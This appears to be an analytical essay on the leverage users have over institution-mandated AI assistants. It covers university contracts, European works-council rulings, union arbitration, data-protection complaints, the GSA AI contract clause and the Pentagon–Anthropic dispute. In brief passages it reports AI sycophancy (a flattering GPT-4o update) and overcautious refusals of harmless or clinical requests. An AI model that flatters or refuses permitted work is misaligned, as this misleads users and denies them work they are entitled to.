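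A petition against renewal, *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, argued that the product was a general chatbot with better privacy and security, and that it did not draw on reliable peer-reviewed sources and gave answers without regard to whether they were correct. It also objected to the expense while campuses were cutting jobs. Sonoma State University laid off 46 faculty members and closed six departments in the month the contract was signed. The petitioners asked the chancellor to let the contract expire, spend the savings on jobs and share decisions about AI with faculty. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 people had signed by March 2026, including over 1,600 faculty, students and alumni of the system. More than 250 people signed in the two days after OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense became public,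 which suggests that some objected to the company more than to the product.

Other faculty wanted to keep the licence. EdSource (2026) quoted two Chico professors, Nik Janos and Zach Justus, who defended it on grounds of equal access and data security. The equal-access argument is a good one for students who use the licence, such as a master's student who told NPR that she would struggle to pay for a premium subscription, but it is weaker for the many who kept using the free version.

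In February 2026 the Cal State Student Association complained that some professors encouraged AI while others penalised any apparent use of it, which caused "confusion, fear, and mistrust". Cancelling the contract wouldn't have solved this, since students could still have used the free version in classes that banned AI.

The university renewed the contract in May for three years, at a total of $39 million. Ed Clark dismissed the petition as unrepresentative and said that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewal. He had a point about the petition, because the 1,600 signatories with a connection to the university would have made up only 0.3% of it even if all of them had been current members. But the survey he cited as evidence of support had no question about the contract, and its results on AI itself were mixed. About 64% of students said that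 AI had helped their learning, while 65% doubted that it was benefiting education overall. A student who held both views could have wanted the licence either kept or cancelled. The committee's unanimity doesn't settle the matter either, because it didn't reflect the disagreement among the faculty.

Some terms did improve. The price per user fell by about a third, graduates can keep their accounts for up to a year, and the university can cancel annually with notice. None of the reports credits the protest for these terms, and a large customer renewing a contract could well have obtained them anyway. The closest thing to a response to a complaint was a promise of "clear, consistent and student-centered guidance" on AI use, but a spokesperson had no further details for EdSource at the time. In September, staff and students were still debating the inconsistent rules, The Poly Post reported.

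Opponents can campaign each year for the system to use its option to cancel. Hyson's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) reported that students at San Diego State University, one of the campuses, protested on 20 October and called on the system to end the contract. The separate University of California system had no such agreement in March, when one of its professors told Mills Rodrigo that she was ready to oppose one. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that by November the University of California was buying ChatGPT Edu for all its students and faculty in a $1.2 million deal, which some faculty called "unwise".

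### Adding a tool and taking one away

The three groups had different kinds of leverage, and they were also asking for different things.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | California State University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | About 1,500 employees, in an internal forum | Staff preferred Claude Code, with no organised protest reported | Faculty, students and alumni, with the faculty union and student association |
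| What they wanted | More tools | To keep a tool | An end to a contract, and money for jobs |
| What they could threaten | Embarrassment in front of customers, and perhaps resignation | Perhaps resignation | Bad publicity, political pressure and refusal to use the product |
| What changed | Claude Code and Codex became available | One division lost Claude Code | The contract continued, with guidance promised |

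Amazon could grant its engineers' request for another assistant without taking Kiro away from those who liked it. The Cal State petitioners asked the chancellor to withdraw a product that some of their colleagues and students valued, a harder request to grant even when the objections are good. Microsoft's staff wanted only to keep what they had, but that meant paying another company for a rival to Microsoft's own product. Users who dislike an approved assistant therefore seem more likely to succeed if they ask for a second one than if they ask the institution to drop the first. Three cases are too few to prove this, especially since Amazon's engineers also had the most commercially useful argument.

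Cal State pays a fixed price for the product, so refusing to use it was a weak threat, at least until the university next decides whether to cancel. Faculty had more influence through their union, which was bargaining for a right to opt out of new classroom technology and backed a state bill to stop the university from replacing faculty with generative AI. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* that by June 2026 the bill was close to passing the legislature and no lawmaker had opposed it. The bill would protect jobs but leave the choice of assistant to the administration.

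The Cal State petition contained one complaint that a vendor might be able to act on, which was that ChatGPT Edu didn't base its answers on peer-reviewed sources. But the petitioners addressed the chancellor and wanted the contract cancelled, so they had no reason to propose improvements to the product, such as a setting that restricted answers to a university's library databases. The renewal terms that the university made public cover the price, the number of users and the right to cancel, but not sources.

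## Legal rights to be consulted and to complain

California State University was free to renew its contract despite the faculty petition. Some users, however, have a right to a hearing that their institution can't refuse. In Germany and France, this right belongs mainly to elected staff representatives, and in a unionised American newsroom it belongs to the union. Under European data protection law, even a pupil has such a right. Most of these rights allow their holders to delay or stop the use of an assistant, but few allow them to get it improved.

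### Germany's veto over software that can monitor staff

Employees of a German company can elect a works council to represent them. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination when the employer introduces technical equipment intended to monitor employees' conduct or performance. The employer then needs the council's agreement, and an arbitration board decides if they deadlock, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

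The Federal Labour Court has long held that equipment need only be suitable for monitoring, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains. An assistant that an employer buys for drafting letters can therefore be covered, although the wording seems to leave it out. The law firm Luther thinks this case law is wrong because it brings practically every piece of software under co-determination and lets some works councils obstruct for the sake of it. The objection is reasonable for a program that records only who last saved a file, but an AI assistant can record everything an employee asks, which gives the council a much better reason to be involved.

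The works council nevertheless lost the first case about ChatGPT. A global manufacturer of medical technology had let its staff use AI for work if they wished, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had put guidelines on its intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction against the guidelines and the use of AI. The court refused on 16 January 2024.

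The court rejected three grounds for co-determination, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*. It thought the guidelines told employees how to do their work, which an employer may decide alone, and did not regulate their general behaviour at the workplace. It also rejected the argument based on health protection. On monitoring, SKW Schwarz noted that the court relied on the company not having installed ChatGPT on its own systems. The employer couldn't look into employees' private accounts. Their browsers kept records, but the works council had already agreed to the rules for those.

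The result would very probably be different if the employer supplied the assistant. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) ties the decision to employers that provide no AI infrastructure. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) predicts that co-determination will apply to a company account, because the employer can see who uses it, when and how often. Some administrators can also read the conversations. A single-assistant mandate therefore removes employees' choice of assistant but gives their works council a co-determination right that it lacked while they used their own accounts.

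The council can use this power to set conditions, such as who may see the usage records and whether managers may use them in appraisals. These conditions could rule out a leaderboard like Amazon's KiroRank. Noerr notes that the Federal Labour Court treats the provision as a right of defence, which gives the council a say in how the employer introduces a system. A council could delay the introduction of Copilot, but it very probably couldn't use this provision to make the employer buy Claude or fix bad summaries. An employer in a hurry might still agree to a second assistant or a complaints procedure in return for the council's consent.

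Public bodies and universities come under separate staff-council laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, points out that the federal staff-council law has no provisions on AI, which has surprised some observers and led to calls to amend it. The Works Constitution Act has had AI provisions since 2021, including one that makes it easier for a council to bring in an expert. Staff councils represent employees, so a student at a German university can't use either law.

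### Consultation before launch in France

French works councils, called social and economic committees, have a weaker right. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must inform and consult the committee before introducing new technologies. The committee's opinion is only advisory, but the employer can't go ahead until the consultation is over, as Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains. The employer must also give reasons for its response to the opinion. If the employer doesn't wait, the committee can ask a judge to suspend the project.

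In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend its rollout of AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. The company had told the council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications, but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and management opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court because staff were already using the tools. The company replied that it was only testing them, according to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*.

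The judge disagreed and ruled that the "pilot phase" was a first stage of the launch, because all the employees concerned were using the tools, at least partly, under real working conditions. The court suspended the tools until the consultation ended, set a penalty of €1,000 a day for breaches and awarded the committee €5,000 in provisional damages (Semaine sociale Lamy, 2025).

Other French courts have since decided similar cases.

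| Date | Court | What the employer introduced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | Nanterre | Several AI applications in a "pilot phase" | Suspension |
| 15 July 2025 | Créteil | Generative AI tools at the publisher Infopro Digital | Suspension |
| 2 September 2025 | Paris | A secure platform for AI tools at the broadcaster France Télévisions | Suspension |
| 2 September 2025 | Paris | A new version of France Télévisions' HR chatbot | No consultation needed |
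| 29 January 2026 | Nanterre | Two programs for managing staff skills at the software company CS Group | Suspension |
| 10 February 2026 | Paris | A four-month Copilot trial with volunteers | No consultation needed |
| 21 May 2026 | Paris Court of Appeal | A media company's editorial assistant and its rules for ChatGPT | Suspension |

According to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the Créteil court was the first to treat AI expressly as a new technology under the statute. The Court of Appeal later read "new technology" broadly, even though AI was already common elsewhere in the industry and some employees had used it on their own initiative. A French employer that lets staff use ChatGPT and writes rules for it therefore runs a risk that the Hamburg manufacturer did not. However, the comparison is imperfect because the French case also involved an in-house assistant on the company's intranet.

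The CS Group case is the most useful for single-assistant mandates. The company was replacing one program, used by two business units, with two others. The judge accepted that the old program already used AI and that the new ones didn't do substantially more. But management had told the committee that adoption would be "inevitable", every employee would be affected, and managers would use the data in annual reviews. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) ordered a consultation for these reasons. By the same logic, an employer that moved everyone from a choice of assistants to Copilot alone would probably have to consult first, especially if it tracked who used it.

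An employer can postpone the consultation by starting with a small trial. In the Copilot case, the trial was short, the participants were volunteers and the company had not yet decided whether to go further. The judge also saw little effect on working conditions, since the assistant wasn't meant for any particular task or job. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* adds that a committee could still demand a hearing if a trial continued until the decision had in effect been made. The law firm, which finds some of the rulings against employers legally debatable, thinks the committee would have lost even if it had relied on the clause about new technologies.

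Employers may not have to consult staff about updates to an AI system. France Télévisions had consulted its committee about the first version of its HR chatbot, which answered about 85% of questions correctly. The second version ran on a large language model, and the committee worried that a wrong answer might lead employees to give up something they were entitled to. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge found that the first version had carried the same risk and that the second only added topics and documents. The broadcaster also argued that suspension was impossible because the vendor no longer maintained the old version. The judge didn't have to decide this point, but it could come up with almost any assistant that runs as an online service. The lack of consultation on updates is a serious gap for users because an update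 can change an assistant's behaviour considerably, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did.

Suspending a tool can also put data at risk. France Télévisions had noticed more and more connections to commercial AI sites from its work computers, and built its secure platform to protect the data that staff were entering. About 800 people had been using it since spring 2024. During the suspension, anyone who still wanted an assistant presumably had a reason to go back to those sites. The company could have avoided the problem by consulting at the start.

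The financial penalties are small for large companies. CS Group, with about 2,200 employees, risked €500 a day for at most 90 days under each of two orders, or €90,000 in all. Large employers probably comply more to avoid being seen defying a court than to avoid the penalties.

### After the consultation at Infopro

Winning such a case can change little, as it did at Infopro Digital, a trade magazine publisher. This account comes from the staff representatives, who were in open conflict with management. After the Créteil ruling, the company switched off only ChatGPT and an assistant called Digi, and not until the end of August. The consultation began in late September. The committees hired a firm of experts, which found employees poorly informed and untrained, and both committees then gave negative opinions.

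Management refused the committees' requests for an AI charter and for regular consultations during the project. It promised a training plan and switched the two tools back on, according to SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025). The committees obtained two detailed expert reports, with substantial contributions from staff. These could be useful evidence in a later negotiation, but the company had met its legal duty and could go ahead.

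In May 2026 Infopro Digital announced that it would cut all 19 permanent copy editor jobs in the two subsidiaries. Five new editors would have to work with AI across 26 titles. In *Infopro Digital : comment licencier économiquement avec 27% de marge* (2026), the union SNJ-CGT complained that AI had gone from optional to compulsory. It also noted that management, after months of denying that AI was a "new technology", was now citing technological change to justify the cuts.

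French unions still consider the right to be consulted worth enforcing. On 30 September 2026, a union of managerial staff at RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, served formal notice that management had not consulted staff representatives about AI. According to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026), management had five working days to meet the union and record the outcome. Workplace elections were due in October, so the union also had a reason to be seen defending its members.

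### The EU's narrow duty to inform workers

Article 26(7) of the European Union's AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) points out that this duty doesn't cover other systems. In employment, high-risk systems are mainly those used to recruit people, evaluate them, or decide on promotion and dismissal. An assistant that summarises case files normally isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the employer used it to rank job applicants.

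Even where the article applies, the employer must tell workers about the system but doesn't have to ask for their opinion. The duty was due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, with those for employment systems now starting on 2 December 2027. Until then, national law on works councils gives employees much stronger rights.

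### A union contract at POLITICO

American companies don't have works councils of this kind, but a union can negotiate similar rights. The PEN Guild, which represents about 260 journalists at POLITICO and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools, bargain over them in good faith and keep human oversight of their work.

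In the summer of 2024, POLITICO published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic National Convention, and later of the vice-presidential debate. It also introduced a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The union filed grievances that August, and the case reached a hearing in July 2025 (Roush, 2025). In November, the arbitrator found that POLITICO had broken the contract by launching both products without the required notice or oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). In May 2026, the union announced that POLITICO would shut down both tools as the remedy.

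Unlike Amazon's engineers, the journalists had a promise that an outsider could enforce. But enforcing it took 21 months, and by then readers had long since finished with the convention summaries. A similar notice clause could plausibly cover an assistant that journalists had to use themselves, though neither of these products was one. Sixty days would be long enough for staff to test the assistant on their own work and ask for changes before the launch.

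POLITICO's journalists wanted the tools removed, so the remedy suited them. An arbitrator can enforce only what the contract contains, and a right to notice and bargaining doesn't guarantee a good assistant. A union that wanted a better assistant would have to negotiate for one, for example through a clause requiring the employer to test reported faults and publish the results.

### A pupil's complaint about school software

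Pupils usually have no union, and their school chooses the software they must use. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, pupils, like anyone else, have the right to ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. A parent can do this for a child.

An Austrian father tried to find out what data Microsoft 365 Education, the school version of Microsoft's office software, collected about his daughter. The school, the Ministry of Education and Microsoft referred him to one another, and none of them could answer, according to CyberInsider's *Austrian DPA finds Microsoft 365 illegally tracked students*. The privacy group noyb took the case to Austria's data protection authority in June 2024.

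In October 2025 the authority found that Microsoft had violated the girl's right of access and had used tracking cookies without consent. It ordered Microsoft to give access to the data and ordered the deletion of the tracking data. The school and the ministry said they hadn't known about the cookies. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reported that Microsoft had given the ministry too little information about what the software did with pupils' data. A lawyer for noyb, which brought the complaint, said Microsoft had tried to shift almost all responsibility onto schools and other national institutions. Much of the coverage relies on noyb, but the authority confirmed that it had issued a decision.

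AFP reported that a second decision, in January 2026, gave Microsoft four weeks to stop using cookies that weren't technically necessary. Microsoft said it was reviewing the decision and that the product met data protection requirements.

The case matters for pupils because they have few other ways to object. A child can hardly refuse the software the teacher uses to set homework, and a sympathetic headteacher may not know what it records or be able to change it. TU Wien's *Microsoft Data Protection Impact Assessment* says that even a technical university can configure or disable some features of Microsoft 365 only to a limited extent. A regulator can give orders directly to the vendor, which none of the other rights described here allows, so one family's complaint could lead to a change for every school that uses the product.

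That power covers only personal data. A pupil has good grounds to complain if her school's assistant keeps her conversations without telling her, but not if it explains fractions badly. In the second case, her right of access could still get her a copy of the conversations to show a teacher. The procedure is also slow, as the first decision took about 16 months, or most of two school years.

### Exemptions for individuals

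Some users only want to be exempted from using a technology. American employers must reasonably accommodate disability and religion unless doing so would cause them undue hardship. In the clearest precedent on compulsory workplace technology, which predates AI assistants, the mining company Consol Energy required its workers to clock in with a hand scanner. Beverly Butcher, an evangelical Christian, refused because he associated the scanner with the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation. Consol had let two employees with injured hands type their numbers on a keypad instead, but it didn't let Butcher do the same. He retired, a jury found for him, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

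Butcher's case was strong because the alternative already existed and cost the company almost nothing. An employee who can write summaries by hand at a similar speed could make a comparable argument about an AI assistant. That argument would be harder to make if the employer had rebuilt the whole job around the assistant. A blind employee whose screen reader doesn't work with the approved product may have a better claim to a different assistant than a colleague who finds Claude more accurate.

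Schools can offer alternatives without examining each pupil's reasons. In 2022 the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg told schools with Microsoft 365 to offer pupils an alternative from the following school year. By contrast, a California State University student whose professor required AI for an assignment would have needed the professor's permission not to use it.

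An exemption is a form of exit, so it protects the person who gets it but does not change the assistant for everyone else.

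## What contracts can make a vendor change

A contract can change the assistant for everyone at the institution, while an individual exemption affects only one person. A buyer of ten thousand licenses can refuse to sign until the vendor accepts its terms. Users don't take part in that negotiation, so they depend on what their institution thinks to ask for and manages to get.

### From data terms to training

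Some contract terms require more changes to a product than others, and a vendor can usually meet data terms without changing the system's answers. ARDC, the commission that regulates lawyers in Illinois, suggests that buyers look for terms that bar the provider from using customer data to improve its services without written consent, limit other uses to a few purposes such as preventing abuse, and require permanent deletion within a reasonable period. The large developers already promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so buyers seldom have to negotiate for that.

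Other terms cover the model's version. Developers tell all their customers when they will retire a model. Anthropic, for example, gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, as Zava noted in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). But a buyer has to negotiate for time to test the replacement, and for a warning when the vendor alters a model without changing its name.

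A buyer may also want control over filters and standing instructions. A school can easily get an assistant that gives hints but not solutions, because vendors offer that kind of setting. A hospital may find it harder to get a filter relaxed so that staff can summarise descriptions of injuries, because the vendor's rules take priority over the customer's.

Permitted uses are even harder to change by contract. A developer's usage policy normally applies to everyone, though an important customer may get exceptions. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

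The deepest change a contract could require is to the model's training. A developer has good reason to refuse this, because training a model differently for one customer means either maintaining a separate version or changing the one everybody uses.

| What the term covers | Example of a request | How readily vendors agree |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No training on staff conversations | Often the default for institutions |
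| Version and notice | A month with the old and new models side by side | Retirement dates are public, but the rest takes negotiation |
| Filters and instructions | Hints but no solutions | Readily for added restrictions, less so for removing the vendor's own |
| Permitted uses | Military work | Sometimes, for important customers |
| Training | More natural Swedish | Rarely more than a promise to try |

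Most institutional contracts are private, so the right-hand column is a rough judgement. It suggests that institutions get terms that protect them more easily than terms that would improve the answers. Institutions can fix some faults without the vendor. If an assistant applies last year's income limit, a benefits agency may be able to put the correct figure in the standing instructions. Fixing stilted Swedish, however, probably requires a change in how the model is trained.

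### One buyer for ten thousand users

A mandate places all of an institution's spending with one vendor, which can give its users more influence than they would have as separate subscribers. Suppose that a fix would cost the vendor F, that the vendor earns a yearly profit of m on each of N seats, and that refusing the fix would raise the probability of losing the contract by q. Looking one year ahead, the vendor gains by making the fix if

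q × m × N > F

Suppose a requested fix would cost a vendor $300,000 and each seat earns it $120 in profit. If an institution has 10,000 seats and a refusal raises its chance of leaving by 30 percentage points, the vendor faces an expected loss of $360,000 and makes the fix. If the institution had split its seats equally among four vendors, each would face an expected loss of only $90,000, and all four would refuse. A private subscriber who is certain to leave over a refusal puts only $120 at risk.

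The argument works best for faults that affect only one institution's work, since private subscribers won't cancel over those.

But a mandate can also lower q, because staff who have used only one assistant are harder to move to another, and the vendor knows it. If q falls to 10%, the vendor risks $120,000 and refuses the fix. An institution that kept two assistants, with 5,000 seats each, could move staff between them more quickly. If that raised q to 60%, each vendor would again risk $360,000. So concentrating seats with one vendor helps only if the institution can still leave.

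Users' requests also compete with other demands on the institution's bargaining power. An institution with 10,000 seats could negotiate $30 a year off each one and save $300,000 annually. A finance director can budget for that saving, whereas nobody knows exactly what better summaries are worth. California State University's published renewal terms, for instance, didn't cover the quality of answers.

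The US federal government is a good test of the argument because it is an enormous customer and publishes many of the contract terms it wants.

### An inbox for two kinds of complaint

Federal agencies must give users of language models a way to complain, but only about certain faults. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

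OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, explains how agencies should put these principles into contracts. Agencies must ask every language model vendor to provide a way for end users to report answers that breach the principles. A general inbox or a named contact for the product is enough. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to create their own process for staff to report such answers. Federal employees should therefore be able to complain to both the vendor and their agency.

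The agency's process matters more, because an agency can threaten to end the contract and an employee can't. OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. In principle, one employee's report could lead to a vendor losing its contract, and few users of institutional assistants have comparable power.

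Much depends on what counts as a breach. If the assistant gives a caseworker last year's income limit, she can argue that the model failed the truth-seeking principle, because she asked a factual question and got a false answer. The vendor can reply that the model was out of date, not untruthful, and the memorandum doesn't settle who is right. A complaint that the assistant is slow, writes clumsy letters or refuses harmless requests fits neither principle. The vendor may still read such a complaint, but the memorandum gives the agency no ground for treating the vendor's refusal to act on it as a default.

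The memorandum also does not require anyone to answer the employee, count the reports or publish what changed because of them, so outsiders have no routine way to find out whether either channel has led to a correction. A short public log of reports and outcomes would be cheap, and would let one agency see when another had already reported the same fault.

The memorandum may help users more by letting agencies demand information. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's development and known risks, and user guides. An agency can also ask about the vendor's standing instructions to the model, the kinds of answers its filters block, the results of its bias tests and, if the vendor didn't develop the model, what the vendor has added to it. With those answers, the agency could often tell an employee whether a refusal came from the agency's settings, the vendor's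 filter or the developer's training, and therefore who could change it. OMB advises against forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but an agency hardly needs those to resolve an ordinary complaint.

Agencies often buy through resellers, which weakens their contractual leverage over the developer. OMB acknowledges that how much a product can be changed then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate through the reseller. An agency that buys Claude through a reseller such as Carahsoft can demand a correction from Carahsoft, but Carahsoft doesn't train Claude. If the agency terminates the contract, Anthropic loses a sale but may never have received the employee's example of what went wrong.

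The memorandum also exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow the requirements there where practicable. A clerk who drafts letters on a military department's ordinary office system should have the reporting process, but an intelligence analyst on a classified network may not. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Contracts signed before then would presumably keep their terms, but agencies would no longer have to include those terms in new contracts.

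### How vendors bargained over the government's terms

GSA, which negotiated the OneGov offers, has since written a standard clause for AI contracts. It published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final text in late September, effective 19 October. The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software with a built-in language model if they process government data. It overrides a vendor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

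Even the federal government had to compromise. GSA's March draft included a licence for "any lawful purpose", which the agency dropped in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts warned that the earlier terms might make federal sales uneconomic for companies that earn most of their money elsewhere. If the leading companies left, the government would have to buy from smaller and less capable ones.

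Baker Botts also objected to a term that would have automatically given the government ownership of any intellectual property a vendor acquired in improvements or feedback tied to government data. This might have discouraged vendors from acting on officials' reports, because a company that used a caseworker's example to fix a fault could have found that the government owned the fix.

GSA received more than 75 comments on the revised clause over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles. The final clause mostly avoids naming the principles and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it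 answers factual questions accurately (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). GSA also set a limit of 25% of the affected order on what a vendor may have to pay towards shutting down a system after the government terminates for cause.

GSA didn't concede every point. The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the vendor had addressed performance problems, while the final text lets it suspend use at any time. The final text is a stronger threat, but the draft tied a model's return to fixing those problems.

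The outcome supports a modest version of the large-buyer argument. The government obtained rights that an ordinary university would struggle to get, but it settled for a promise of effort on the model's training. Zava advises private companies to copy the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

### Warnings and test periods

Under the final clause, a vendor that identifies a material change for the worse must tell the government within seven days. This covers changes that make answers less truthful, weaken the model's safeguards, reduce its performance or increase bias. The notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm it found. The June draft would have required 30 days' advance notice, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

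Under a clause requiring notice within seven days, OpenAI could have reported its sycophantic update of April 2025 several days after restoring the previous model. The company could see the problem by 27 April, so a notice on 4 May would have met the deadline. That notice would still have told an agency which week's work to recheck. The clause would help more with longer-lasting faults, such as the GPT-5.2 reasoning setting that OpenAI mistakenly left shortened for over three weeks. But the seven days start only when the vendor identifies a harmful change, so the clause gives little protection against a fault that only users have noticed.

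A planned replacement gives an agency more time. Before a vendor withdraws a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The government may also run its own automated tests on the product as configured for its users. Zava values this because testing the model alone wouldn't show how the configured service behaves.

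These rights could keep complaints useful for longer. Suppose the benefits agency removes the personal details from every confirmed wrong answer and keeps the question with the correct reply. After a year it has 400 test cases, mixed with ordinary claims that the assistant handled well. The current model gets 8 of them wrong (2%) and its replacement gets 20 wrong (5%). A difference that large is unlikely to be chance. With only 100 cases, the same rates would produce 2 errors and 5 errors, a difference that could easily be chance.

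The caseworker would then have to report the income limit only once, and the agency would check it again before each model change. The agency could also show the vendor exactly which cases had got worse. Zava points out that an evaluation window is of little use to an agency without its own test suite.

The agency should also control where it runs these tests. OpenAI planned to shut down its testing tool, Evals, on 30 November 2026. An agency that relied on Evals would have had to rebuild its tests before using them on a new model.

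Buying through an intermediary shortens the time here too. If another company decides to retire the model, the vendor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. A reseller that used all five days would have left its customer 54 of the 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough for a 30-day test if the successor was ready, but it might not be with a shorter notice period or a late successor.

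### Records, data and the person at the keyboard

For assistants that carry out tasks in several steps, the clause requires the vendor to supply a summary of the actions taken, the sources retrieved and the model chosen for each step, but only if the system records this information. The summary needn't reveal the model's reasoning, but it could make a complaint much more precise. If an assistant gave the wrong income limit because it had retrieved last year's table, the agency could replace the table the same afternoon. Without the summary, the caseworker might blame the model and wait months for the next version.

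The data terms are also stronger than a typical promise not to train. When a contract ends, the vendor must delete government data and anything it built from them for the government, including adapted models and search indexes, and document the deletion. The June draft gave the government ownership of its data and barred vendors from using them for training or commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. The final text also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. Jessica Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test, thought the definition clarified which information is protected, but noted a tension between protecting it and letting vendors maintain a good product.

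If forty officials at one agency rephrase the same question about asylum procedure on one morning, the vendor could learn from the pattern that its assistant handles the subject badly, but also what the agency is working on. The government has good reason to keep that pattern confidential, but it then needs a safer way to tell the vendor about the fault.

The clause gives its main rights to the government as customer. An employee can't use it to demand a test, see a vendor's notice or have a bad model suspended. An agency could pass these benefits on by forwarding the notices to staff and adding their complaints to its tests, which would take little effort.

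The government and its employees may also want different things from a model. The clause lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supported testing for bias but didn't know what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political use than the drafts, but would still let an official try to "force the hand of a vendor". A historian at a federal museum, for example, might want a frank answer that a political appointee considers ideological. The government's bargaining power would then work against the historian, and against many other users too if the vendor changed its general model to satisfy the government.

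### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious dispute of this kind was over permitted uses. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

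In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days, by 2 September, at the latest.

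Each side had a serious argument. A military needs to know before an operation that its software will do what the contract allows, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country defends itself. But a company may decline to sell a product for uses it considers dangerous, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Both arguments are compatible with ending the contract. The Pentagon's designation went further by also stopping other companies from using Claude in their work for the department.

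Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The judge found that Anthropic's products didn't pose a meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

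The majority's reasoning shows a limit on what any contract can do. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform functions the department considered authorised. A contract can permit a use, but the developer still trains the model, and the model may refuse. A buyer that gets a use permitted may therefore have to negotiate again about filters and training. A hospital faces the same problem if its contract allows clinical work but its assistant won't discuss overdoses.

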